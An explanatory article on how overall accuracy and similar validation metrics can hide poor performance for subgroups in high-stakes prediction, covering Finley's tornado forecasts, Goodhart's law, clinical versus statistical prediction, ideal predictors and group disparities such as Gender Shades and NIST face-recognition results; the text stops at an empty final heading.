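# Accuracy as a validation metric in high-stakes settings: how a good average can hide harm

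## Accuracy, validation and Goodhart's law

A predictive model uses recorded facts about a person or situation to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a tumour is malignant or whether a borrower will repay a loan. Hospitals, welfare agencies, courts and banks use such models to help decide whom to treat, investigate, detain or lend to. These settings are high-stakes because a wrong prediction can damage someone's health or deprive them of liberty or income. Before anyone uses a model, its developers usually test it on cases with known answers and summarise the results in one or two numbers. A validation metric is a number computed from test data and used to decide whether a model is good enough. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of all cases that a model classifies correctly.

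A model can be more accurate overall than its rivals and still serve some group of people much worse than those rivals do. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. It explains some failures of accuracy but not others, though critics often use it to explain this one.

### How a model is trained, tested and approved

Developers train a model on records of past cases. Each record contains predictors, such as age, blood pressure or an X-ray image, and a target, also called a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should learn to predict. During training, a program adjusts the model so that its predictions match the targets as closely as possible. A flexible model can also fit chance patterns in its sample that will not recur in the next one, and it then performs worse on new people than on those in the sample. Statisticians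 call this overfitting.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed how much a model's score can be inflated by testing it on the patients used to build it. They took data from a clinical trial with 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days, and built models to predict death in hospital from 14 predictors, ten of which were noise. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 times over, and scored each model on its own sample. The score was the AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A model built on all the data scored 0.815. In the small samples, scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, so a team with a few hundred patients could have concluded that its model was nearly perfect. In very large samples the inflation almost disappeared.

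The usual protection is to hold some data back. Developers train the model on a training set and measure it on a separate test set. They hope, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts it, that the test set will behave like a fresh sample, but it stops doing so if they keep reusing it. Suppose 100 models guess by tossing a coin, and the test set has 100 cases split evenly between yes and no. The average model gets 50 cases right, but the luckiest will typically get about 62. If a developer picks that model and reports its score on the same test set, the high score reflects only luck. Machine learning competitions address this by ranking the final entries on a second test set that the organisers have kept secret.

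A single split of this kind is still the most common way to validate models in health care, according to *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*. Collins and colleagues advise against it. In a small dataset, it leaves too few patients to build the model and too few to test it, and researchers may be tempted to split again until they like the result. They prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation. Developers divide the records into several parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been used for testing.

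All of this is internal validation, because the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as testing the finished model on people from another place, period or setting. Machine learning researchers draw a similar line between in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution data, which do not.

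When a hospital, an agency or a regulator decides whether to use a model, the validation results are often its main evidence. There is no agreed pass mark, and Collins and colleagues call the question of how poor is too poor subjective. They also object to the word "validated". Strictly, it means only that somebody ran a validation study. The model may have done badly in that study, yet readers can mistake the label for a sign of approval for clinical use. Collins and colleagues add that nobody can prove a model valid once and for all, because performance varies between hospitals and from year to year.

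### The basic metrics

In this invented example, a model screens 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. A confusion table sorts the people by the model's prediction and whether they have the disease.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all people it classifies correctly, 890 (80 + 810) out of 1,000, or 89%.

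These four quantities hang together in one equation:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common the disease is. With the numbers above, it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. The weights do not reflect how much it matters to find a case, and when the disease is rare, sensitivity has little effect on accuracy. A rule that flags nobody would miss every sick person but be right about all 900 healthy people, giving it an accuracy of 90%, one point higher than the model's. Flagging nobody gives higher accuracy whenever the model's false alarms outnumber its hits, as they do here by 90 to 80.

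Most models return a probability. To turn it into a yes or no, users set a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which they take an action such as treatment. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50%, but doctors seldom weigh the two errors equally. For ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, Van Calster and colleagues report that a common recommendation is to choose the more extensive operation when the probability is at least 10%.

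The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the AUROC or c statistic) doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so it measures discrimination, the ability to tell the two apart. The table gives a crude AUC if each of the 100 sick people is paired with each of the 900 healthy ones, making 90,000 pairs. The model flags only the sick person in 64,800 pairs and only the healthy person in 1,800, and the other 23,400 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 76,500 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.85. A model that gives everyone a separate probability has fewer ties and usually a different AUC, but the counting works the same way. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

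Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the 170 people the model flags, 80 (47%) are sick. If the model had given these people risks averaging 47%, its predictions for them would be well calibrated on average. If it had given them 90%, it would have frightened many of them for nothing, but the AUC would not change as long as the predictions stayed in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below the threshold for the operation she needs, but the AUC would still be 0.91.

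### Finley's tornado forecasts

The weakness of accuracy for rare events has been public knowledge since 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. From March to May he predicted, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured a tornado. Murphy (1996) pooled the results in *The Finley Affair*.

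| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, an accuracy of 98.2%.

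Finley's forecasts had some value. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, shows from the same table that he caught slightly more than half of the tornadoes, although 72% of his tornado warnings were false alarms. A constant forecast of "no tornado" catches none. Accuracy wrongly ranks that constant forecast above Finley's because 98 of every 100 forecasts were for periods without a tornado. The count of those periods is also uncertain. Finley noted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory, so some of the "no tornado" forecasts counted as correct may have missed tornadoes that nobody reported.

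The metric proved harder to fix than to criticize, and three proposed replacements gave different scores for the same table. Gilbert estimated that a forecaster issuing 100 warnings at random would get about two hits by luck, subtracted those, and got a success ratio of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure equal to sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and got 0.523. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle got 0.142. Their measures have since reappeared several times, often under other names, and Murphy found them still in wide use a century later. Medical statisticians call Peirce's measure the Youden index. Van Calster and colleagues reject it as a guide to setting thresholds because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine.

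In 1888 Doolittle went further than Gilbert had. He argued that Finley's mistake was to average success rates over "heterogeneous classes of predictions" at all, and thanked him for illustrating "the worthlessness of such computations". Those classes were tornado and no-tornado forecasts, but the objection applies equally when the classes are groups of people.

### Two models, two groups

In this example, two models are up for approval, and the population of 10,000 has 9,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. The figures are again invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

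| | Group A (9,000) | Group B (1,000) | Everyone (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model 1, errors | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Model 2, accuracy | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| Model 2, errors | 450 | 400 | 850 |

Model 2's overall accuracy is 1.5 percentage points higher than Model 1's, with 150 fewer errors in total. But errors in group B rise from 100 to 400, so two in every five people there receive a wrong prediction. Someone who sees only the last column cannot see this increase.

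Overall accuracy weights each group by its size. Here it is 0.9 times the accuracy in A plus 0.1 times the accuracy in B, so a one-point gain in A offsets a nine-point loss in B. Model 2's five-point gain in A could therefore have offset a 45-point drop in B. If its accuracy in B had been 45%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss between the two answers, the models would have tied on overall accuracy.

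Switching to the AUC helps little. If the condition is equally common in both groups, then of every 100 random pairs of a case and a non-case, 81 come entirely from group A, 18 include one person from each group, and one comes entirely from group B. How well a model separates sick from healthy people within group B therefore has little effect on the pooled AUC. Worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the subgroup where it is least accurate, does reverse the ranking, with Model 1 at 90% and Model 2 at 60%.

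This doesn't automatically make Model 1 the better choice. Model 2 spares 450 people in group A an error, so anyone who counts all errors equally will prefer it. But the people who gain are not the people who lose, and the table doesn't show how much an error harms either of them. A missed cancer and a needless second scan each count as one error. Where the law allows it and group membership is recorded, a hospital may be able to avoid the choice by using Model 2 for group A and Model 1 for group B, which would produce only 550 errors. The hospital would see this option only after splitting the results by group.

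### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to try to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist and adviser to the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. McIntyre (2000), in a note on the law's origins, quotes one explanation from a reference work, which is that financial institutions can easily create new types of assets that fall outside whatever definition of money the authorities are tracking.

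Goodhart stated his law at a conference hosted by the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney in July 1975. The bank traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". He said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart (2015), in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, called this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He added, in a point that later retellings tend to omit, that those who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. Anyone who has staked their reputation on a model's test score faces the same temptation.

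The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes. The more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, he wrote in the 1970s, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some forces offered burglars lighter punishment if they confessed to other unsolved burglaries, and some of the confessions were probably false. In another example, private contractors in Texarkana, whose fee for teaching disadvantaged pupils depended on gains in test scores, taught them the answers to items on the final test.

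In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) thinks Campbell probably had the idea first. Manheim distinguishes Campbell's observation that people exploit metrics from Goodhart's that an inference about a system can stop holding when the rules change, even if nobody cheats.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's account of the "audit explosion" in British universities, where national bodies had begun to grade teaching, research and administration. Strathern condensed a formulation by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin into "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everybody expects to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about a graduate. This version applies much more broadly than Goodhart's remark about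 statistical regularities, and it omits his qualifier "tend to".

### Poor from the start, or spoiled by use

Goodhart's law seems to apply naturally to machine learning. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) observes that when a deep learning model is trained, "a measure is the target" by definition. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) counts overfitting and many standard metrics, including accuracy, as instances of the law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways such failures happen.

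But a metric can mislead even when no one is trying to improve their score on it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Finley was not gaming his percentage, but accuracy was already a poor proxy for useful tornado warnings when he first computed it. The remedy for a poor proxy is to replace it with a better one. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* discusses Goodhart's law alongside Steven Kerr's essay "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", which is a familiar example among management scholars of using a poor proxy.

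Other metrics start out sound but become less reliable. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so announces marks for asking questions. Pupils then ask questions to get marks, and asking questions is no longer a sign of learning. Test scores for models can become unreliable in the same way. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways this happens: developers train on public data that contain the test items, they report results selectively, or they tune a model to please the people who rate it. As they do so, the score increasingly measures the tuning. A more elaborate metric doesn't prevent this if developers can see it and aim at it. Fresh test data helps, as does secrecy of the kind used in competitions.

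The two-group example can belong to either kind, depending on its history. If a hospital compares two finished models and picks the one with 91.5%, overall accuracy was a poor guide to how group B would fare from the start, because it always gave B only a tenth of the weight. Suppose instead that, among the models people used to build, those with higher overall accuracy generally did better in both groups. Developers then search through thousands of candidates for the highest overall score and find models that do better in A but worse in B. The earlier regularity has collapsed under pressure, much as Goodhart described. The 91.5% figure is correct in both cases, unlike the reported accuracy of the luckiest of the hundred coin-tossers, which is wrong and will fall back to 50% on new cases.

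A hospital or agency whose model scores well still needs evidence that the model is fit for a high-stakes decision. Van Calster and colleagues deny that any value of the AUC makes a model useful, and they do not accept good discrimination and good calibration together as grounds for using one. *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* holds that validation has to weigh the size and consequences of errors, which an analyst can do only in context. Finley's contemporaries had the same idea. Murphy quotes an 1890 paper on the Signal Service's weather forecasts, which held that "the proper test of the service is its value to the community".

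Specialists disagree about how to test a predictive model. Some hold that accuracy on new data, measured honestly, is the best evidence likely to be available before the model is used. Others don't trust an average until they have seen the results for each group it covers. Still others score a model by how much its true and false positives matter to the decision at hand, for instance with net benefit, which subtracts weighted false positives from true positives. And some think no test on past records is enough, because what matters is how people fare once doctors or officials act on the predictions.

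## The case for judging models by predictive accuracy

Some specialists would approve a model mainly on its predictive accuracy, meaning good scores on new data, whatever the metric. Anyone with the model and the test data can recompute such a score, and teams using different methods can compare their results on the same cases. A developer who dislikes the result has to build a better model, because arguing won't change the score. These advantages depend on a fair test, and developers can spoil the test by reusing its data.

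A hospital or court that rejects a model still has to decide about each patient or defendant. Usually it relies on the unaided judgement of a doctor or judge, who also makes mistakes and may make more of them with some groups than with others. On this view, a model should be compared with the record of doctors and judges, not with perfection.

### Formulas against experts

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions. In clinical prediction, a specialist weighs the information informally, while statistical prediction applies a fixed rule based on past cases. Meehl asked which is more accurate when both use the same information and the question has only a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released. He thought open-ended questions still needed clinicians.

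*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates Meehl's case in modern machine learning terms and describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board and chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence and whether a man had held a job. Each factor in a man's favour earned him one point. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, and of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess then compared his score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men who had come before the board.

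| | Correct when predicting success on parole | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man. The score's lead was small, since each psychiatrist matched or nearly matched it in one column, but neither did so in both. About half of the men it predicted would fail did not.

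Meehl's book covered about 20 comparisons, and clinicians did not outperform formulas in any of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. A second meta-analysis, which Recht also reports, covered 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured statistics, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinicians. So a formula often only matches an expert, but it seldom does worse and is usually cheaper to run.

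*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) presented evidence that even a simple formula beats clinical intuition at predicting a numerical outcome. The formula adds up the predictors with equal weights, without fitting the weights to any data.

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a more recent challenge, an experiment by Dressel and Farid. They showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a risk tool that American courts use. The small difference weakens the sales case for COMPAS, but it fits Meehl's finding that formulas often match people's accuracy and seldom do worse. It also shows that a model can predict as well as people do and still be wrong about one person in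 three.

Clinicians had two main objections to Meehl. One was that every case is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied that if patients were unique in that sense, a doctor could not learn from past patients either. The other objection was that experts notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Meehl accepted that a clinician might spot the broken leg when a formula could not. But he wanted someone to count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and to ignore the clinicians if they still do worse than the formula.

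### Judges and bail

Bail is a harder test, because judges' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A judge decides whether to jail or release a defendant before trial, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' decisions with those an algorithm would have made. The records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done, so nobody can check whether the algorithm would have been wrong to release someone the judge jailed.

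Kleinberg and colleagues relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The outcomes of all 90 defendants released by the lenient judge are on record. An analyst can have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest of them to jail, then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the 80 released by the strict judge. Both approaches jail 20 people out of 100, and the comparison needs no guess about anyone's behaviour. However, this method can only test jailing more people than lenient judges do. To simulate releasing people whom even lenient judges jail, an analyst has to estimate their behaviour from how similar defendants behaved after release.

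In one simulation, the algorithm's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell in the simulations, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve the gains while reducing racial disparities. These results matter because judges may care about more than the total number of crimes, and a model that predicts only crime could do worse on their other concerns. The gains are large, but they come from a simulation in which every judge follows the algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues say that realising them depends on being clear about how predictions lead to decisions and what those decisions are meant to achieve.

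### The ideal predictor

The evidence so far concerns averages, and a good average can hide harm to a group. Defenders of predictive accuracy reply that, in theory, a model with the best possible predictions is also the best possible model for every group.

The argument starts by sorting people into cells, so that everyone in a cell has the same recorded features, such as the same age, sex and test results. A model has to give everyone in a cell the same prediction, because it has no information that would tell them apart. Let q be the share of people in the cell who have the outcome, and p the probability that the model predicts for them. One common way to score p is the Brier score, the squared difference between the prediction and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. Lower is better. The average loss in the cell is then

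q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the model's prediction. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when the model predicts exactly q and positive otherwise. If 30% of the people in a cell have a disease, predicting 30% gives an average loss of 0.21, the lowest possible, and predicting 50% gives 0.25.

The loss for the whole population is the average of the losses in the cells, weighted by the number of people in each. A model that predicts q in every cell therefore has the lowest possible loss overall, and statisticians call it Bayes optimal. It also has the lowest possible loss for any group that the features can define, such as women over 70, because the group is a collection of cells and its loss is a weighted average of their losses.

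Recht shows that under any score fixed in advance, not just the Brier score, the best prediction for a cell depends only on q. For plain accuracy, the best prediction is the more common answer in the cell. Two doctors can work from the same correct probabilities even if one treats at a risk of 10% and the other at 50%.

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) points out that a model is Bayes optimal if and only if no other model beats it on any group. In the earlier example of two models and two groups, Model 1 does better than Model 2 on group B, so Model 2 is not the best possible model, provided that group membership is among the features. Using Model 1 for group B and Model 2 for group A would reduce total errors, so someone looking for accuracy has a reason to fix group B's poor treatment.

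Globus-Harris and colleagues built a repair procedure on this idea. Outsiders submit a group that a model serves badly, together with another model that does better on it. A program checks the claim on held-out data and, if the claim holds, uses the new model for that group. This lowers the error both in the group and overall, and later repairs can raise it only slightly. They proved that the process soon reaches either the Bayes optimal model or one that the participants can no longer improve. Outsiders have to supply a better model because some groups, such as photographs of partly hidden faces in face recognition, are hard for any model.

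For the same reason, even an ideal predictor generally performs differently across groups when the groups differ in their features or their risk, as Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. A gap in performance is therefore weak evidence that a model is at fault. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that, under reasonable conditions, a model whose loss is close to the ideal is also close to being calibrated in each group. But as the loss approaches the ideal, the model violates two other common standards of fairness more strongly. One requires that people with the same outcome get similar scores whatever their group, and the other requires that scores do not differ between groups at all. Anyone who aims for the ideal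 predictor has to give up those standards in most real populations.

### Noise, bias and variance

Real models fall short of the ideal, and may fall further short for some groups than others. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts, each with its own remedy.

- Noise is the error that even the ideal predictor would make with the recorded features. Developers can reduce it only by measuring something new about people.
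- Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that arises because the type of model cannot fit the true pattern, as when a straight line has to fit a curve. A more flexible model reduces it.
- Variance is error that arises because the model would have come out differently with another training sample. More data reduces it, especially data on the group that has too little.

If noise differs between two groups, a model can give them equal errors only by using new information or by making worse predictions for someone than it could. Some methods make predictions worse by randomising part of them. Chen and colleagues consider that unethical in tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is, and would rather spend money on data.

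They tested the idea on census records of 32,561 people, predicting whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 45% of the women who did and 39% of the men. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people, the gap in missed cases between women and men shrank by 40%. They estimated that it would be about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. More data would do little to narrow the gap in false predictions of high income. The model made that error for 11% of lower-earning men and 3% of lower-earning women, and the projected gap with unlimited data was still about 8 points. One of their noise estimates was clearly higher for men, which suggests that the recorded features explain men's incomes less well.

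Among managers and executives, by contrast, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the census categories for managerial jobs may be too broad to explain women's pay, and that finer ones could help. In a second test, they predicted deaths in hospital from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. The AUC was 0.81, but among cancer patients the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. White patients were the largest group but did not have the lowest error, so group size alone does not explain the differences. In a third test, on book reviews, they projected that adding reviews of books by women, the less represented gender, might remove the gap in error entirely.

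### What the argument assumes

The proof about the ideal predictor is correct, but it applies to a model that no one has. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) notes that computing the ideal trade-off between groups exactly would take infinite data. A model estimated from a finite sample can strike a different balance between groups from the one its designers intended. Developers also usually can't tell how close their model is to the ideal. According to *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), the Bayes optimal classifier is typically unavailable in practice, so researchers often can't measure noise or bias directly. A developer can therefore rarely prove that noise explains a group's high error, even if it does.

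The model also has to be flexible enough to learn different patterns for different groups. If a high level of a blood marker signals danger in one group and a low level signals danger in another, a single straight-line formula can't fit both, and training will tend to favour the larger group. A flexible model can learn both patterns, but only if its features indicate which group a person belongs to. Otherwise, people from both groups who have the same feature values get the same prediction, even when their risks differ.

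Even then, the ideal predictor is only as good as the features on record. If a hospital collects tests that work well for men and poorly for women, the best possible model will be less accurate for women. The repair procedure of Globus-Harris and colleagues cannot fix this, or detect a problem in people missing from the data. But if many people use the procedure to try to improve predictions for a group and fail, the developers probably need better data on that group.

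The target a model is trained to predict can also be biased. Suppose doctors diagnose a disease less often in one group than in another where it is equally common. The ideal predictor of recorded diagnoses will give the first group lower risks, and it will score well on test records with the same gaps. Pfohl and colleagues warn that nobody can detect such errors from the data alone, without knowing how the bias arose. Chen and colleagues left label bias out of their analysis.

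Finally, the future has to resemble the past. Recht observes that technology companies constantly retrain their models because predictions become outdated, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years. Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Pfohl and colleagues think accurate prediction for every group is a reasonable goal when people at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone. But they say an accurate model can still cause harm, because its fairness depends on what happens to people when someone acts on its predictions.

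Recht accepts Meehl's result but thinks the contest was "rigged". Once both sides agree to count success on average, the best method is almost by definition the one that learns from past averages, so anyone who wants the highest average should choose the formula. But Recht argues that the people a decision affects care more about what happens to them than about the average, and that a doctor or judge with some discretion can consider benefits the score leaves out.

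## The case for judging models group by group

Some specialists want separate results for each group of people a model will affect, and would not approve a model that performs very badly for any one group. Some would also change how developers train the model. They can accept the proof about the ideal predictor and still hold these views, because no hospital or police force has such a predictor. When two real models are compared, the one with the better average may make four times as many errors in the smaller group as the other model does, as in the example of two models and two groups.

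Part of the case is ethical. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) treats an equal share in the benefits of a medical system as a matter of justice. It also says the maxim "first, do no harm" favours asking what a system's worst mistake could be, as well as how well it can perform. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) adds a medical reason. Serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones, so a group too small to noticeably change the average may contain the patients with the most to lose.

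### Why training neglects small groups

Training normally minimises the average loss over all the training cases. Like overall accuracy, this average weights each group by its size, so a small group has little influence on the model. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds appeared over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 1.2%, showed a waterbird on land. A change to the model that cut the loss by one unit on each of the remaining pictures would lower the average loss even if it added 80 units to each of those 56.

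With these proportions, a model that ignored the bird and used only the background would classify 95% of the training pictures correctly, but it would get every waterbird on land wrong. Only the 5% of pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird would push the model towards using the bird itself.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way. When they restricted the network so that it could not fit every training picture, it classified 97.6% of those pictures correctly overall, but only 35.7% in the worst group. Without the restriction, it classified every training picture correctly, but its accuracy on new pictures was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Even a perfect training score in every group therefore doesn't show that a model will do well on new cases, so an evaluator needs to test it on new cases from each group.

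### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether someone is male or female. None of the companies published accuracy figures for these programs on existing test sets.

Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at the photographs that researchers were using to test such programs. One collection, which the US government had released with the aim of geographical diversity, consisted of 79.6% lighter-skinned people. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4%. So they assembled a new collection of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin colour, and the study counted the three lightest types as lighter and the rest as darker. In April and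 May 2017 the programs made these errors:

| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the collection but accounted for well over half of each program's errors. Splitting the results by skin type alone would have been misleading for Face++. Its error rate was 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, but among men, skin type made almost no difference.

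The average also depends on who is in the test set. The government collection was 59.4% lighter-skinned men. If IBM's program had kept the same error rate for each group on that collection, its overall error would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%, and a company could have truthfully reported the lower figure.

Image quality doesn't fully explain the gap, even if the African parliaments' photographs were worse. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African members, who included many people with darker and lighter skin and whose photographs were consistent in pose and lighting. In this group, Microsoft's program made no errors on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting oneself as a man or a woman,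 that were uncommon in the training data.

### Face recognition in 2025 and 2026

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. These algorithms compare photographs to decide whether they show the same person, a task that Gender Shades did not test.

Face recognition has become much more accurate since then. In the talk *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes searches that find a person among 12 million others from photographs in shadow or taken at a steep angle. According to Grother, a leading recent algorithm will always find someone who is in the database if the photographs are good enough, not too old and not manipulated. But Grother lists demographics among the remaining caveats, along with twins and deliberate attacks.

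Face recognition systems make two kinds of error. A false non-match fails to link two photographs of the same person, often because of poor photography, such as bad lighting of dark skin. A false match links photographs of two different people. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false match rates vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent, and that one possible cause is too few faces from a group in the training data.

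Grother gives figures for one algorithm, at one threshold, comparing men aged 20 to 35 with other men of that age born in the same country. The algorithm produced a false match about once in 24,000 comparisons for men born in Poland, once in 1,600 for men born in Vietnam and once in 1,550 for men born in Ghana. Suppose the police compare one photograph with those of 10,000 such men, none of whom is the person they want. At these rates, they should expect less than one false match if the men were born in Poland, and six or seven if they were born in Ghana. NIST cautions that some search algorithms do not compare a photograph with each one in the database separately, so their error rates need separate tests.

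Singal reported in September 2026 that the gaps between demographic groups persisted in NIST's latest results for matching pairs of photographs (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). The gaps are shrinking among the newest programs for a related task, estimating age from a face, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

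A false match matters most when someone acts on it. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on searches that compare recorded images with police photographs. It found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities as suspects, according to *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage. Some investigators did not know that they had to treat a match as a lead and check it before acting.

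### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

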